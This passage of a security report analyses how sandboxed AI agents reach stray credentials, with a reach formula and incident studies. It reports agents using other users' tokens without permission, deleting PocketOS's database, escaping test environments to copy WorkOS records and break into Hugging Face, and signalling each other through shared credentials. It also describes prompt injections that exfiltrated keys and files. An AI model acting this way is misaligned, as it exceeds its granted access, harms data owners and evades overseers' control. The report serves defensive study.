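| Companies' code servers and software stores left open to the internet | 80,000 | About 10,000 (about 13%) |

The last column gives minimum figures. GitGuardian checks whether a credential works by trying it on the service that issued it, so it needs a separate test for each service and a connection to it. It can't test a password for a database on a company's internal network, but an agent inside that network might easily use it. The 21,891 MCP credentials that GitGuardian didn't confirm therefore include both dead and untestable ones, in unknown proportions. Some working credentials are nearly harmless because they open only a test system. GitGuardian puts the low-impact share at around 10%.

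The headline count covers only text in public commits, so it also leaves out private code, chat messages, support tickets and files on people's laptops. GitGuardian has data on some of these places from organisations it monitors. It found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded in 2025, 28% came entirely from outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. Organisations that pay for scanning may differ from those that don't, so these percentages may not hold for companies in general.

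Many leaked credentials keep working for years. GitGuardian retested the ones it had confirmed in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Coding agents contribute to the leaks. Over 2025, 3.2% of the commits that developers made with Claude Code leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian's monthly figures don't quite fit this average, since even their August peak of 31 credentials per 1,000 commits is slightly below it. They then fall to 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as for commits made without an AI tool. A person usually decides what to publish, so the agent isn't solely responsible for these leaks.

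The Shai-Hulud data is the closest of these samples to what an agent with a shell would find. About 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically, and the rest were personal workstations. Around 30% of the machines held more than ten credentials, and 5% held more than 100. On average, each working credential was in roughly eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and tool caches, and an agent would need to find only one of them.

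### Calculating an agent's reach

An agent's reach is everything it can read or change, including what it can open with credentials it finds on the way. To calculate what it can read, start with the stores that the sandbox lets it read directly. A store here is anything with its own access rule, such as a folder, a file share or a database. Then look for working credentials in those stores, add whatever the credentials open, and search the new stores in the same way. In symbols:

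- R₀ is the set of stores that the sandbox lets the agent read at the start.
- K(R) is the set of working credentials in the stores R.
- A(K) is the set of stores that the agent can open with the credentials K, given the sandbox's network rules.

Each round of the search then follows the rule

R(i+1) = R(i) ∪ A(K(R(i))),

where R(0) is R₀ and ∪ means putting two sets together. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. It always stops, because the set never shrinks and an organisation has a limited number of stores. The final set is everything the agent can read. The same credentials also determine what it can change, which is worth noting beside each store.

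The function A takes the whole set of credentials at once because some stores can be opened only with several credentials together. For example, reading LastPass's backups required three keys, so checking what each key opened by itself would have missed the backups.

Suppose the retailer has a sandboxed agent that can read a project folder, an image folder and a folder of old session logs. One log contains a token for the company's file share. Somebody has saved two database logins on the share, one live and one expired. The live login opens a reporting database that contains 40,000 customer records and no credentials.

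| Round | Stores the agent can read | Working credentials in them | Store they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Project, images, logs | Share token | File share |
| 1 | Project, images, logs, file share | Share token, live login | Reporting database |
| 2 | Project, images, logs, file share, reporting database | Share token, live login | None |

The agent's reach grows from three stores to four and then to five, where it stops. The expired login doesn't count, because K includes only credentials that work. The number of stores is a poor guide to the danger, because each step adds one store but only the second gives the agent access to customer records, all 40,000 of them.

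### Shortening the chain

The administrator could cut this chain in several places, with different results.

| Change | What the agent can still read | Stores |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the token from the logs | Project, images, logs | 3 |
| Revoke the live database login | Project, images, logs, file share | 4 |
| Deny the agent the logs folder | Project, images | 2 |

Removing the token keeps the agent out of the file share and the database, and the agent can still use the other logs. But the share still contains a working database login, so a colleague or another agent with access to the share can open the database.

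Revoking the login leaves this agent with access to more stores, but it protects the customer records from everyone who has a copy of the login. It also stops the reporting program that uses the login until somebody gives the program a new one. If someone on staff saves the new login in the same file on the share, the agent can reach five stores again.

Denying the agent access to the logs folder leaves it with the smallest reach, but it also loses whatever it needed from the logs. The change doesn't stop anyone who copied the token earlier from using it. GitGuardian found that some of the software stores in its sample had closed to the public within weeks, but in several cases credentials from them still worked.

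The results change if a developer has also pasted the token into a settings file in the project folder. Removing the token from the logs then makes no difference, and the agent still reaches all five stores. Denying the agent access to the logs folder leaves it with four, including the customer database. Revoking the database login still protects the customer records. The Shai-Hulud machines held an average of eight copies of each working credential, so an administrator who deletes only the copy that happened to turn up has probably not reduced what an agent can reach. Replacing the token would limit the agent to its original three stores however many old copies remained, as long as the new token wasn't saved in any of those three.

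### The take-grant model

This calculation is a simple version of an old idea in access control theory. In 1976, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder introduced what became known as the take-grant model. It represents a computer system as a diagram, with a point for each user, program and file, and arrows showing the rights that one has over another.

Two special rights, take and grant, let other rights spread. If an agent has the take right over a file share, and the share has the right to read a database, the agent can acquire the right to read the database. The grant right lets its holder pass on rights it already has. Other rules cover adding points and removing rights. A program can check whether a particular user could ever obtain a particular right through some sequence of these steps, and the check takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

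That speed depends on how simple the rules are. In the same year, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that if a system's rules for changing permissions can take any form, no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

The formula for reach covers only the equivalent of taking, in which an agent reads a file containing a credential and gains the rights that come with it. It leaves out the equivalent of granting, as when a colleague pastes a password into a conversation with the agent, or another agent writes one into a shared memory file. To cover those cases, an administrator would have to add the credentials that people and programs might plausibly hand over.

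### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that nobody notices and intervenes. At Equifax, nobody did for 76 days. With working traffic inspection and a limit on queries, the attackers might have had the same calculated reach but much less time to use it. Detection only helps if it is quick, and the theft of Cloudflare's support cases took only minutes. A long chain through closely watched systems can be safer than a short one that nobody monitors, even if its calculated reach is larger.

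An agent's reach can change while it works, as it did for Huang's agent when a code editor connected to the same machine, so a description of its reach at a single moment can be incomplete. For a task that lasts several days, a cautious administrator would count every credential that works at any time during the task. Some barriers are also temporary. For example, a weak master password may only delay access to a stolen vault.

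The formula also omits software flaws. The Equifax attackers started without any credential, so the formula would have treated them as outsiders with no access. An administrator can account for a known flaw by adding the stores it exposes, but can't account for an undiscovered one. People can also extend reach in ways that are equally hard to list, as Uber's contractor did by approving a stranger's login.

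Filling in K is the hardest part in practice, because somebody has to know which credentials are in each store. A list based on the company's records will leave out stray credentials, and omitting a single token can make the calculation miss a whole chain of stores. In the example, an administrator who doesn't know about the token in the session logs would calculate a reach of three stores, while the agent could reach five.

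## What AI agents have done with data and credentials they found

A calculation of reach shows what an agent could open with the credentials around it, but an agent that finds a working password may still leave it alone or ask its user first. In several known cases, agents used what they found. Three varied cases from 2026 involved two tokens at Anthropic, a deleted database at the software company PocketOS, and customer records taken from WorkOS, which sells login services. The cases differ greatly in how closely they relate to stray copies.

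### Two tokens at Anthropic

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use late versions of the model for everyday work and asked them to report anything worrying or surprising. Staff reported hundreds of observations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's abilities and behaviour, describes two that involve credentials.

In one incident, an employee asked the model to open a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) on GitHub. The model wasn't logged in. It could have asked the employee to log in, but it searched an internal system, found an access token that somebody had misplaced there, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

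The token was a stray plaintext credential in almost every respect. Anyone who found it could use it, and the word "misplaced" suggests that nobody was keeping track of it. GitHub's records would normally attribute a pull request made with the token to its owner rather than to whoever used it.

The second case is less clear. The model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, the company's messaging service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to ask a question-answering bot in a public channel. The message appeared under its user's name. Nobody had set the model up to post as its user, but staff had intentionally given it broad permissions on that computer, and the token may have been where the Slack software normally keeps it. The case is therefore closer to ambient authority than to a stray copy.

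Anthropic mentions no harm from either incident. It says better instructions can curb some of this initiative in coding work, and it changed Claude Code accordingly, but instructions didn't help when the model operated a computer through its screen.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, also running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. About 30 hours later, the founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage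 at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

An AI agent needed a Railway token to delete a volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held both the live data and Railway's backups of it.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that he would never have stored it if he had known it could also delete volumes. He blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment were available, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. None of the tokens he lists is limited to managing domains. A token limited to the staging environment might have protected the live database, but a token for the whole project might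 not have.

Crane's account predates the recovery of the data, and many people who repeated it missed that recovery. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while customers were arriving to pick up cars. Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing this and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed it.

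Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel, but doesn't specify which set Railway used. Railway already delayed deletions made through the panel by 48 hours, and has since applied the same delay to deletions requested by programs.

The token fits the subject well, since the agent found it in a file it had no need to open, and coding agents can read most files by default. It may not have been strictly stray, because Crane had put it there himself and may have remembered it. The outcome fits less well, because PocketOS lost data for a few days but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't leak any.

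### Customer records at WorkOS

On 30 October 2026, a WorkOS employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of its customer record systems. The company traced the use to an internal tool that sales and support staff use to look up accounts. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the activity to an AI agent that first got into the tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on the 30th.

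The tool should have been reachable only from inside the company, but anyone on the internet could send it requests. It also accepted a predictable credential that developers use when testing on their own machines, so the agent could log in once it had found the tool. Nothing limited how fast the agent could make requests after that. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but hadn't yet moved this one.

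The agent took names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, along with account histories and information about how customers used WorkOS products. It also took summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. WorkOS found no effect on systems beyond sales and support.

WorkOS at first took this for an attack. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, reported signs of an AI-assisted hacking framework and discussed the growing use of agents in real intrusions. A security researcher then contacted the company and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running security benchmarks with the ARTEX framework when the agent left its test environment. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's records to WorkOS's logs. The researcher told WorkOS that they had deleted the data and not shared it, though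 WorkOS describes no independent check of the deletion.

Of the three cases, this one has the least to do with stray copies. The surge of queries in the customer record system suggests that the tool fetched records as the agent asked for them. If so, the tool was a second route to the original data, and blanking out the originals would have left the agent with little to read. The agent didn't find the credential in a forgotten file either. WorkOS could have deleted every old export and log without preventing the theft.

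The incident did create stray copies. For several days, WorkOS's customer records were on a stranger's computer, outside all of WorkOS's controls and without its knowledge.

### Credentials used during security tests

Agents have also used other people's credentials during tests of their hacking ability. In July 2026, agents that had left their test environment at OpenAI used publicly exposed credentials. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 of them in a single public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and passed them to other agents. The group then broke into parts of Hugging Face's own systems. Anthropic describes a similar exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 got into real systems using credentials it had found during the task and, later, a security company's leaked credentials.

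Both companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards for these tests and had told the models to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. That is reasonable for break-ins this severe, but it is less reassuring about credentials, because the Opus 4.6 and PocketOS agents took tokens without permission during routine office and coding work.

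### Zeal, prompt injection and harmful intent

An agent may use a token it finds for quite different reasons. If its user asks for a stock report and the figures are on the file share, the retailer's agent might overzealously use the token in its logs to fetch them. It might also obey a prompt injection in a supplier's email and copy the share to an outside address, even if the user's request was harmless. Or a thief who has taken over an employee's account might order the agent to look for tokens and use them, in which case the harmful intent is the thief's.

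The best explanation of the Anthropic and PocketOS cases is that the agents were overeager to finish their tasks. Each agent met an obstacle in a task its user had assigned, and the credential offered a way past it. Opus 4.6 also showed this habit when no credential was involved. To use an internal tool in a way its makers didn't support, the model set a variable whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for anything other than its intended purpose would be fired.

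Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after studying the incidents in its own security tests. It calls the behaviour recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to solve the exercise even when doing so could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise.

Telling an agent to stay within bounds helps, but not reliably. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next move, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When it came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A rule given at the start of a long session may therefore have little effect on what an agent does hours later.

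Rules also have gaps. The PocketOS agent afterwards admitted breaking a rule that prohibits destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. The rule doesn't cover deleting a storage volume, which is worse than any of the git commands it prohibits.

Nobody has reported a prompt injection in any of the three main cases, but the hidden instruction described earlier, which made Claude Code read and send out keys, shows that one could produce the same result. A model that is good at resisting injections can still do too much for its own user. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, reported the best result then seen on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Yet in Anthropic's later replications of the security incidents, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to act against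 outsiders.

Harmful intent is hard to infer from an agent's actions. WorkOS spent days treating a researcher's accident as an attack, because an accident and an attack would leave similar logs. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) reports a similar dispute. An engineer at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, admitted testing agents on a competitor, Primcloud. Primcloud's founder says the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network. Primcloud lost no data. Both a test and an attack could have involved those steps, so the difference depends on what the engineer intended and what Primcloud had allowed.

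Nothing in these cases suggests that the intent was the model's own, but part of the evidence is what models write about themselves, which is weak evidence. Crane's headline refers to a confession because, when he asked, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model can write a fluent explanation afterward whether or not it describes what caused the action. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at various points in the incident about the harm it might be doing. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic promised that operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

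In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents to models that believed they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' statements alone. Its finding that the models had no further goals is better supported because it also rests on their actions over many hours, during which they kept working on the exercise.

### How often it happens

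No one has published the share of tasks in which an agent uses a credential without permission. The closest evidence from everyday work is still the Opus 4.6 study. Besides collecting staff reports, Anthropic had another AI model check about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took in Claude Code during internal testing. The check found "occasional incidents" of the same sort, including more cases of aggressively acquiring tokens, but nothing worse. Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found.

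A 10% sample can also miss a good deal. If the checker picked actions independently, and using a stray token took five actions, the chance that it looked at even one of them would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

It would then still have to recognise the action as a problem. A sample like this is enough to show that the behaviour recurs, but it could miss rare and serious cases.

Figures for later models come from larger tests but are no more specific to data and credentials. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks modelled on its own staff's work, and the model drew about half as many higher-severity flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misconduct in general, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to credentials. OpenAI also acknowledges in the model's system card that a model may behave better when it realises it is in a simulation than it would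 at work. Anthropic, by contrast, raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in September 2026 after disclosing its incidents, a judgement based on severity as much as frequency.

Anthropic searched for other cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. After finding a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

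| Transcripts searched | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 security tests with possible internet access | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| About 481 million of many kinds | 7 | About 1 in 69 million |

The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model presumably had no opportunity to reach an outside system, so including them made the behaviour look rarer without adding much information about the model. Both counts also exclude cases like the misplaced GitHub token, which an agent used inside its own company.

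The rates were very different in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real settings, partly because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

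These results are compatible, because the rate of incidents is the product of two other rates:

incidents per task = q × p,

where q is the share of tasks in which the agent is stuck and a usable credential is within reach, and p is the chance that it then uses the credential without asking. The big transcript counts mix q and p together, while the simulated exercise fixes q at 1 and measures something like p. Suppose that the situation arises in one of the retailer's tasks in a thousand, and that p is 30%. The retailer would then have three incidents in every 10,000 tasks. If its agents completed 20,000 tasks a day, that would be about six a day, even though anyone who watched a few hundred tasks would probably see none.

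Both numbers in this example are invented, and q will vary between organisations because it depends on how many stray credentials people have left. Anthropic hasn't published a rate measured on its own machines, and such a rate wouldn't apply to the retailer anyway.

### Why incident reports can't supply the rate

Incident reports are a poor substitute because they mostly cover cases that somebody noticed. Crane could hardly overlook the loss of his database, and his post about it drew more than 6.8 million views. But when an agent uses a colleague's token to finish a job without saying so, the user is satisfied and the login looks normal. Anthropic learned about its GitHub case while it was asking staff for such reports, which few companies do. Even a developer that looks for incidents can be slow to find them. The fourth of Anthropic's break-ins took place in January 2026, and Anthropic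 didn't identify the transcripts that contained it until August.

The reports can also be wrong about what happened. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". The AI-written summary doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. Someone counting incidents would have recorded an attack from WorkOS's statement of 2 November, but an accident from the update four days later.

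Even a complete and accurate list of incidents would not be enough to calculate a rate. That would also require the number of times an agent could have used a credential but left it alone, or told its user and waited for an answer, and those sessions produce no incident to report.

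## How far sandboxing depends on data hygiene

Even without knowing how often agents misuse what they find, an operator can ask how much a sandbox depends on data hygiene. That means knowing where copies of sensitive data are, deleting the ones nobody needs and protecting the rest. The argument that it depends heavily has four premises:

1. A sandbox limits the places an agent can use, not the information it can get.
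2. Organisations hold untracked copies of sensitive data in places their agents may use.
3. Capable agents search widely and recognise what they find.
4. Some agents will use what they find, through their own error, a prompt injection or somebody's harmful intent.

A sandbox protects data only as well as the organisation knows which copies of it the agent can reach. For example, if the retailer's administrator doesn't know that the marketing folder contains home addresses, the sandbox may let the marketing agent read them.

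A sandbox can contain an agent only as well as its administrator knows which plaintext copies are within the agent's reach. This is an upper limit, because an administrator who knows about every copy still has to delete or protect them, and the sandbox may have flaws of its own. The administrator can safely ignore a copy in the finance folder if the agent has no way to get there. An organisation can therefore learn more about the places its agent can reach, or reduce the number of those places. Much of the disagreement about hygiene is over which works better.

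### Limits that follow the information

One objection is that an operator can restrict information as well as the places an agent can reach. Labels like Flowsh's stay with data as an agent copies it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest another kind of limit, which allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: exposure to text from strangers, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. A property still counts for the rest of the session after the agent gives up the permission that brought it, because the agent has already read the data.

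In their scheme the agent pays for extra access from a budget, and the price rises as it nears the forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the three properties that the session already has, the multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

One property gives a multiplier of 1.5, and two give 3. With all three, the formula would give infinity, so the system refuses the request.

But someone has to decide which permissions give access to sensitive data. The retailer's administrator would mark the marketing folder as harmless, so the system would count only two properties even though the agent could read a supplier's email, open the address spreadsheet and post to a website. Labels have the same weakness. Limits on information are worth having, but they also depend on someone knowing where the sensitive information is.

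### Machines with no company data

A sandbox on a fresh machine with no company data contains no untracked copies of that data, no matter how many have collected in the company's shared folders.

Creating a new machine for each run removes stray copies from the machine itself, but test machines often share services. In July 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's internal models found material for a signing key in a package service's cache, in a part that anyone could read without logging in. OpenAI reports that earlier agents had left it there and that the later ones used it to regain administrator access. The copy remained because replacing the machines did not clean the package service.

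A fresh machine also limits the work an agent can do. Anthropic runs code for its chat product in temporary containers on its own servers, where a mistake can do little damage. The agent there has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's files, so this setup suits a self-contained calculation but not a job such as tidying the retailer's marketing documents.

### How widely agents search

Most tasks need only a few files. An agent changing the colour of a header has no reason to open last year's logs, and a copy that no agent opens does no harm. On this view, judging the danger by the number of copies within reach greatly overstates it.

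This objection is weak because agents search more widely when the obvious route fails. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Claude Fable 5 why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar and suggesting that it look at the page's dependencies. A few minutes later, he found it opening his own browser and navigating to the faulty dialog, although he hadn't told it to control a browser. It did no damage, but it had gone well beyond the files he had pointed it to.

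OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one hacking evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Agents that spent more effort reasoning also used the board more. The agents had reduced safeguards and had been told to hack, so the ratio won't apply to office work. The tendency to look elsewhere when stuck probably will, since the PocketOS agent also went looking for a token only after a credential had failed.

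An agent does not always have to search for credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examines leaks in agents' skills, which can include code as well as instructions. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. When a skill's code prints a key to help its developer trace a fault, the key ends up in the conversation, where the agent reads it. Of the leaked credentials, 89.6% were immediately usable.

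### Better training and closer oversight

Developers are making agents less likely to misuse what they find. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, notes that the models better resist prompt injections hidden in material they read. Anthropic says Claude Code's automatic review catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen. After its own incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its hacking task. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from OpenAI's products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold.

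These large improvements weaken the premise that some agents will use what they find, but they don't yet make it false. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly went against its user's intentions. Of these, 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use. Like other incident reports, the catalogue can't show how often such incidents happen. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But a monitor that examines the logs afterwards is too late to stop an agent from reading a file.

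Training helps least when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, a researcher running a security exercise at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the file where Amazon's tools store cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have done the same, since the request came from the person entitled to make it. It concludes that the only reliable defences were to block the outgoing message or keep the key file out of the agent's reach.

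### Blocking outbound traffic

An operator might accept that the agent will read stray copies and focus on keeping their contents inside the sandbox. This makes reading the copies much less harmful, and it would have stopped the theft in Anthropic's exercise. But an agent that can send nothing out is rarely useful, and any output the operator permits could leak the data.

An outside report showed Anthropic how files could leave the sandbox of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so the network rules allowed that address. A malicious file in the user's folder could supply hidden instructions and an attacker's key for the same servers. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly," but the files still got out. It fixed the problem by adding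 a filter that accepts only the session's own token.

Data can also leave in the agent's finished work. If the retailer's agent drafts a newsletter and includes a real customer's address from the spreadsheet as an example, the address goes out when a colleague sends the newsletter. Blocking internet traffic also does not protect internal systems, because an agent that finds a database password can still delete records if it can connect to the database.

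### The flaws behind the Hugging Face incident

Sandboxing depends on more than data hygiene. In the gravest incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through previously unknown software flaws, mainly in the package service. Cataloguing every stray file on OpenAI's network would not have fixed those flaws. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the escape to requests that no control checked, a service with more network access than the task required, and shared storage that connected runs meant to be separate.

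After the escape, stray credentials helped the agents get into Hugging Face's systems. The agents may not have needed them, because agents that can find several unknown flaws in a few days might well have found another way in. The credentials also belonged to strangers, so OpenAI could not have cleaned them up.

The incident is consistent with the argument, which is only that a sandbox can be no better than the organisation's knowledge of the copies within reach. But it shows that for a highly capable agent with instructions to hack, the sandbox may fail well before it reaches that limit. OpenAI concluded that no single control is fully robust and that each aim needs several independent controls. An office agent without instructions to hack is less likely to look for unknown flaws, and for that agent a forgotten password is the more likely problem.

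### The arithmetic of many copies

A small chance that an agent can read any particular copy becomes a large one when there are many copies. Let p be the chance that a given copy is readable and n the number of copies. If the chances are independent, all the copies are unreadable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the agent can read at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If there are 100 copies of the retailer's address table and p is 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the result for other invented values.

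| Copies | Each readable with chance 1% | Each readable with chance 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Deleting half of the 100 copies lowers the chance from 63% to 39%, a reduction of less than half. The last deletions help most. Going from 100 copies to 90 lowers the chance by about 4 percentage points, while going from 10 to none lowers it by nearly 10. A clean-up that misses a few dozen copies can therefore leave much of the risk in place.

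Halving p and keeping all 100 copies also gives 39%. On this arithmetic, halving the chance that an agent can open any given copy helps about as much as deleting half the copies.

If an agent has a 1% chance of being able to read each of 100 plaintext copies, and those chances are independent, it has a 63% chance of being able to read at least one. In practice the chances are rarely independent, because one cause can expose many copies. If all 100 are on one file share, for example, a single setting determines whether the agent can read them, so there is a 1% chance that it can read all of them and otherwise it can read none. The average number of readable copies is one in both cases, but exposure is less frequent and more extensive when the copies share a setting.

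Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose a sandbox maker is equally likely to choose a default that hides every copy or one that gives each copy an independent 2% chance of being readable. The average chance per copy is still 1%, but the chance that the agent can read at least one of 100 copies is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 43%.

Finding one copy can also make the others easier to reach. For example, a password in one file may open the share that holds the other 99. OpenAI gave many research workloads the same credential for its package service, and agents in separate sandboxes used it to leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw. Multiplying the sandboxes' individual chances of failure would have underestimated the risk. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how fast risk can grow with the number of copies, but it shouldn't be used as a forecast for any company.

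### Permissions chosen for each task

Some security researchers want to limit agents' access so that data hygiene hardly matters. If an agent writing a newsletter never gets permission to open old exports, it makes no difference whether someone forgot to delete them. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that chooses an agent's permissions before each task begins.

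The test used 600 synthetic tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the fewest permissions needed to complete it, chosen from 15 permissions such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, and the 15 weights added up to 31.

The system has three layers. First, each department has a fixed set of permissions that its agents may not exceed. Second, a small AI model, the classifier, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Third, a set of prohibitions separates pairs of permissions that are risky together. For example, an agent that can read a database loses the ability to make web requests, unless company policy allows its department both. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100, comparing it with an agent that always holds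 all 15 permissions.

| Layers in use | Risk-weighted permissions removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounted for nearly all of the effect. What it granted each task scored about 4.9 out of 31 on average, of which only 0.53 was more than the task required. Training it took only about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

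However, more than a fifth of tasks would stall or have to ask a person for more access. Noyan had decided beforehand that the system would be fit for use if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission and its precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, was at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks at its standard setting but granted more unneeded permissions.

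All the tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the system would perform under attack. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too many permissions if an attacker has altered the task description. The prohibitions, which are meant as a backstop, are weak. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments and none in the other three. In the first three, they also blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks.

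Fixing the system's main remaining weakness depends on data hygiene. The permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the excess risk that the classifier left. It covers both harmless and sensitive records, so even a perfectly accurate classifier can't grant access to one without the other. Noyan proposes splitting the permission by the sensitivity of the data, which requires someone to know which data is sensitive. An agent could still read a forgotten address export in a table marked harmless. Choosing permissions for each task greatly reduces the number of places an organisation has to know about, but the organisation still has to find out what the remaining places contain.

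### Agents that have to read widely

The opposing view is that narrow access defeats the purpose of an agent. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on agents that run supercomputer jobs, notes that these agents must read logs, tools and shared files to be useful, and that these can also carry hostile instructions. If such an instruction redirects the agent, the account's security controls may not detect it, because the agent is still using valid credentials and permitted commands. Anthropic says its staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier, and that its developers are more productive as a result. If agents have to read this much, they can find whatever data people have left in the places they read.

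This view is right about the trend but overstates how much agents have to read. Most access is broader than necessary. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they used. An organisation could remove much of that excess without making its agents less useful, although it is still hard to predict what access the next task will need.

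Narrowing access also has to work over a whole session, because an agent that opens one harmless folder after another can gather far more data than anyone intended, even if each request is within the rules. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and identified limiting this kind of accumulation and enforcing the rules at the moment an agent uses a tool as the two main unsolved problems. Until both have good solutions, cleaning up stray copies will have to make up for some of what access design can't do.

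### How much each deployment depends on hygiene

How far sandboxing depends on data hygiene varies with how much an agent can read and how easily its operator can reduce that access. The laptop has two grades because this dependence changes so much with its read rules.

| Deployment | Dependence on hygiene | What the operator has to know about |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on a fresh machine | Low | The disk image, mounted folders and shared services |
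| Coding agent that can read only the project | Moderate | The project folder |
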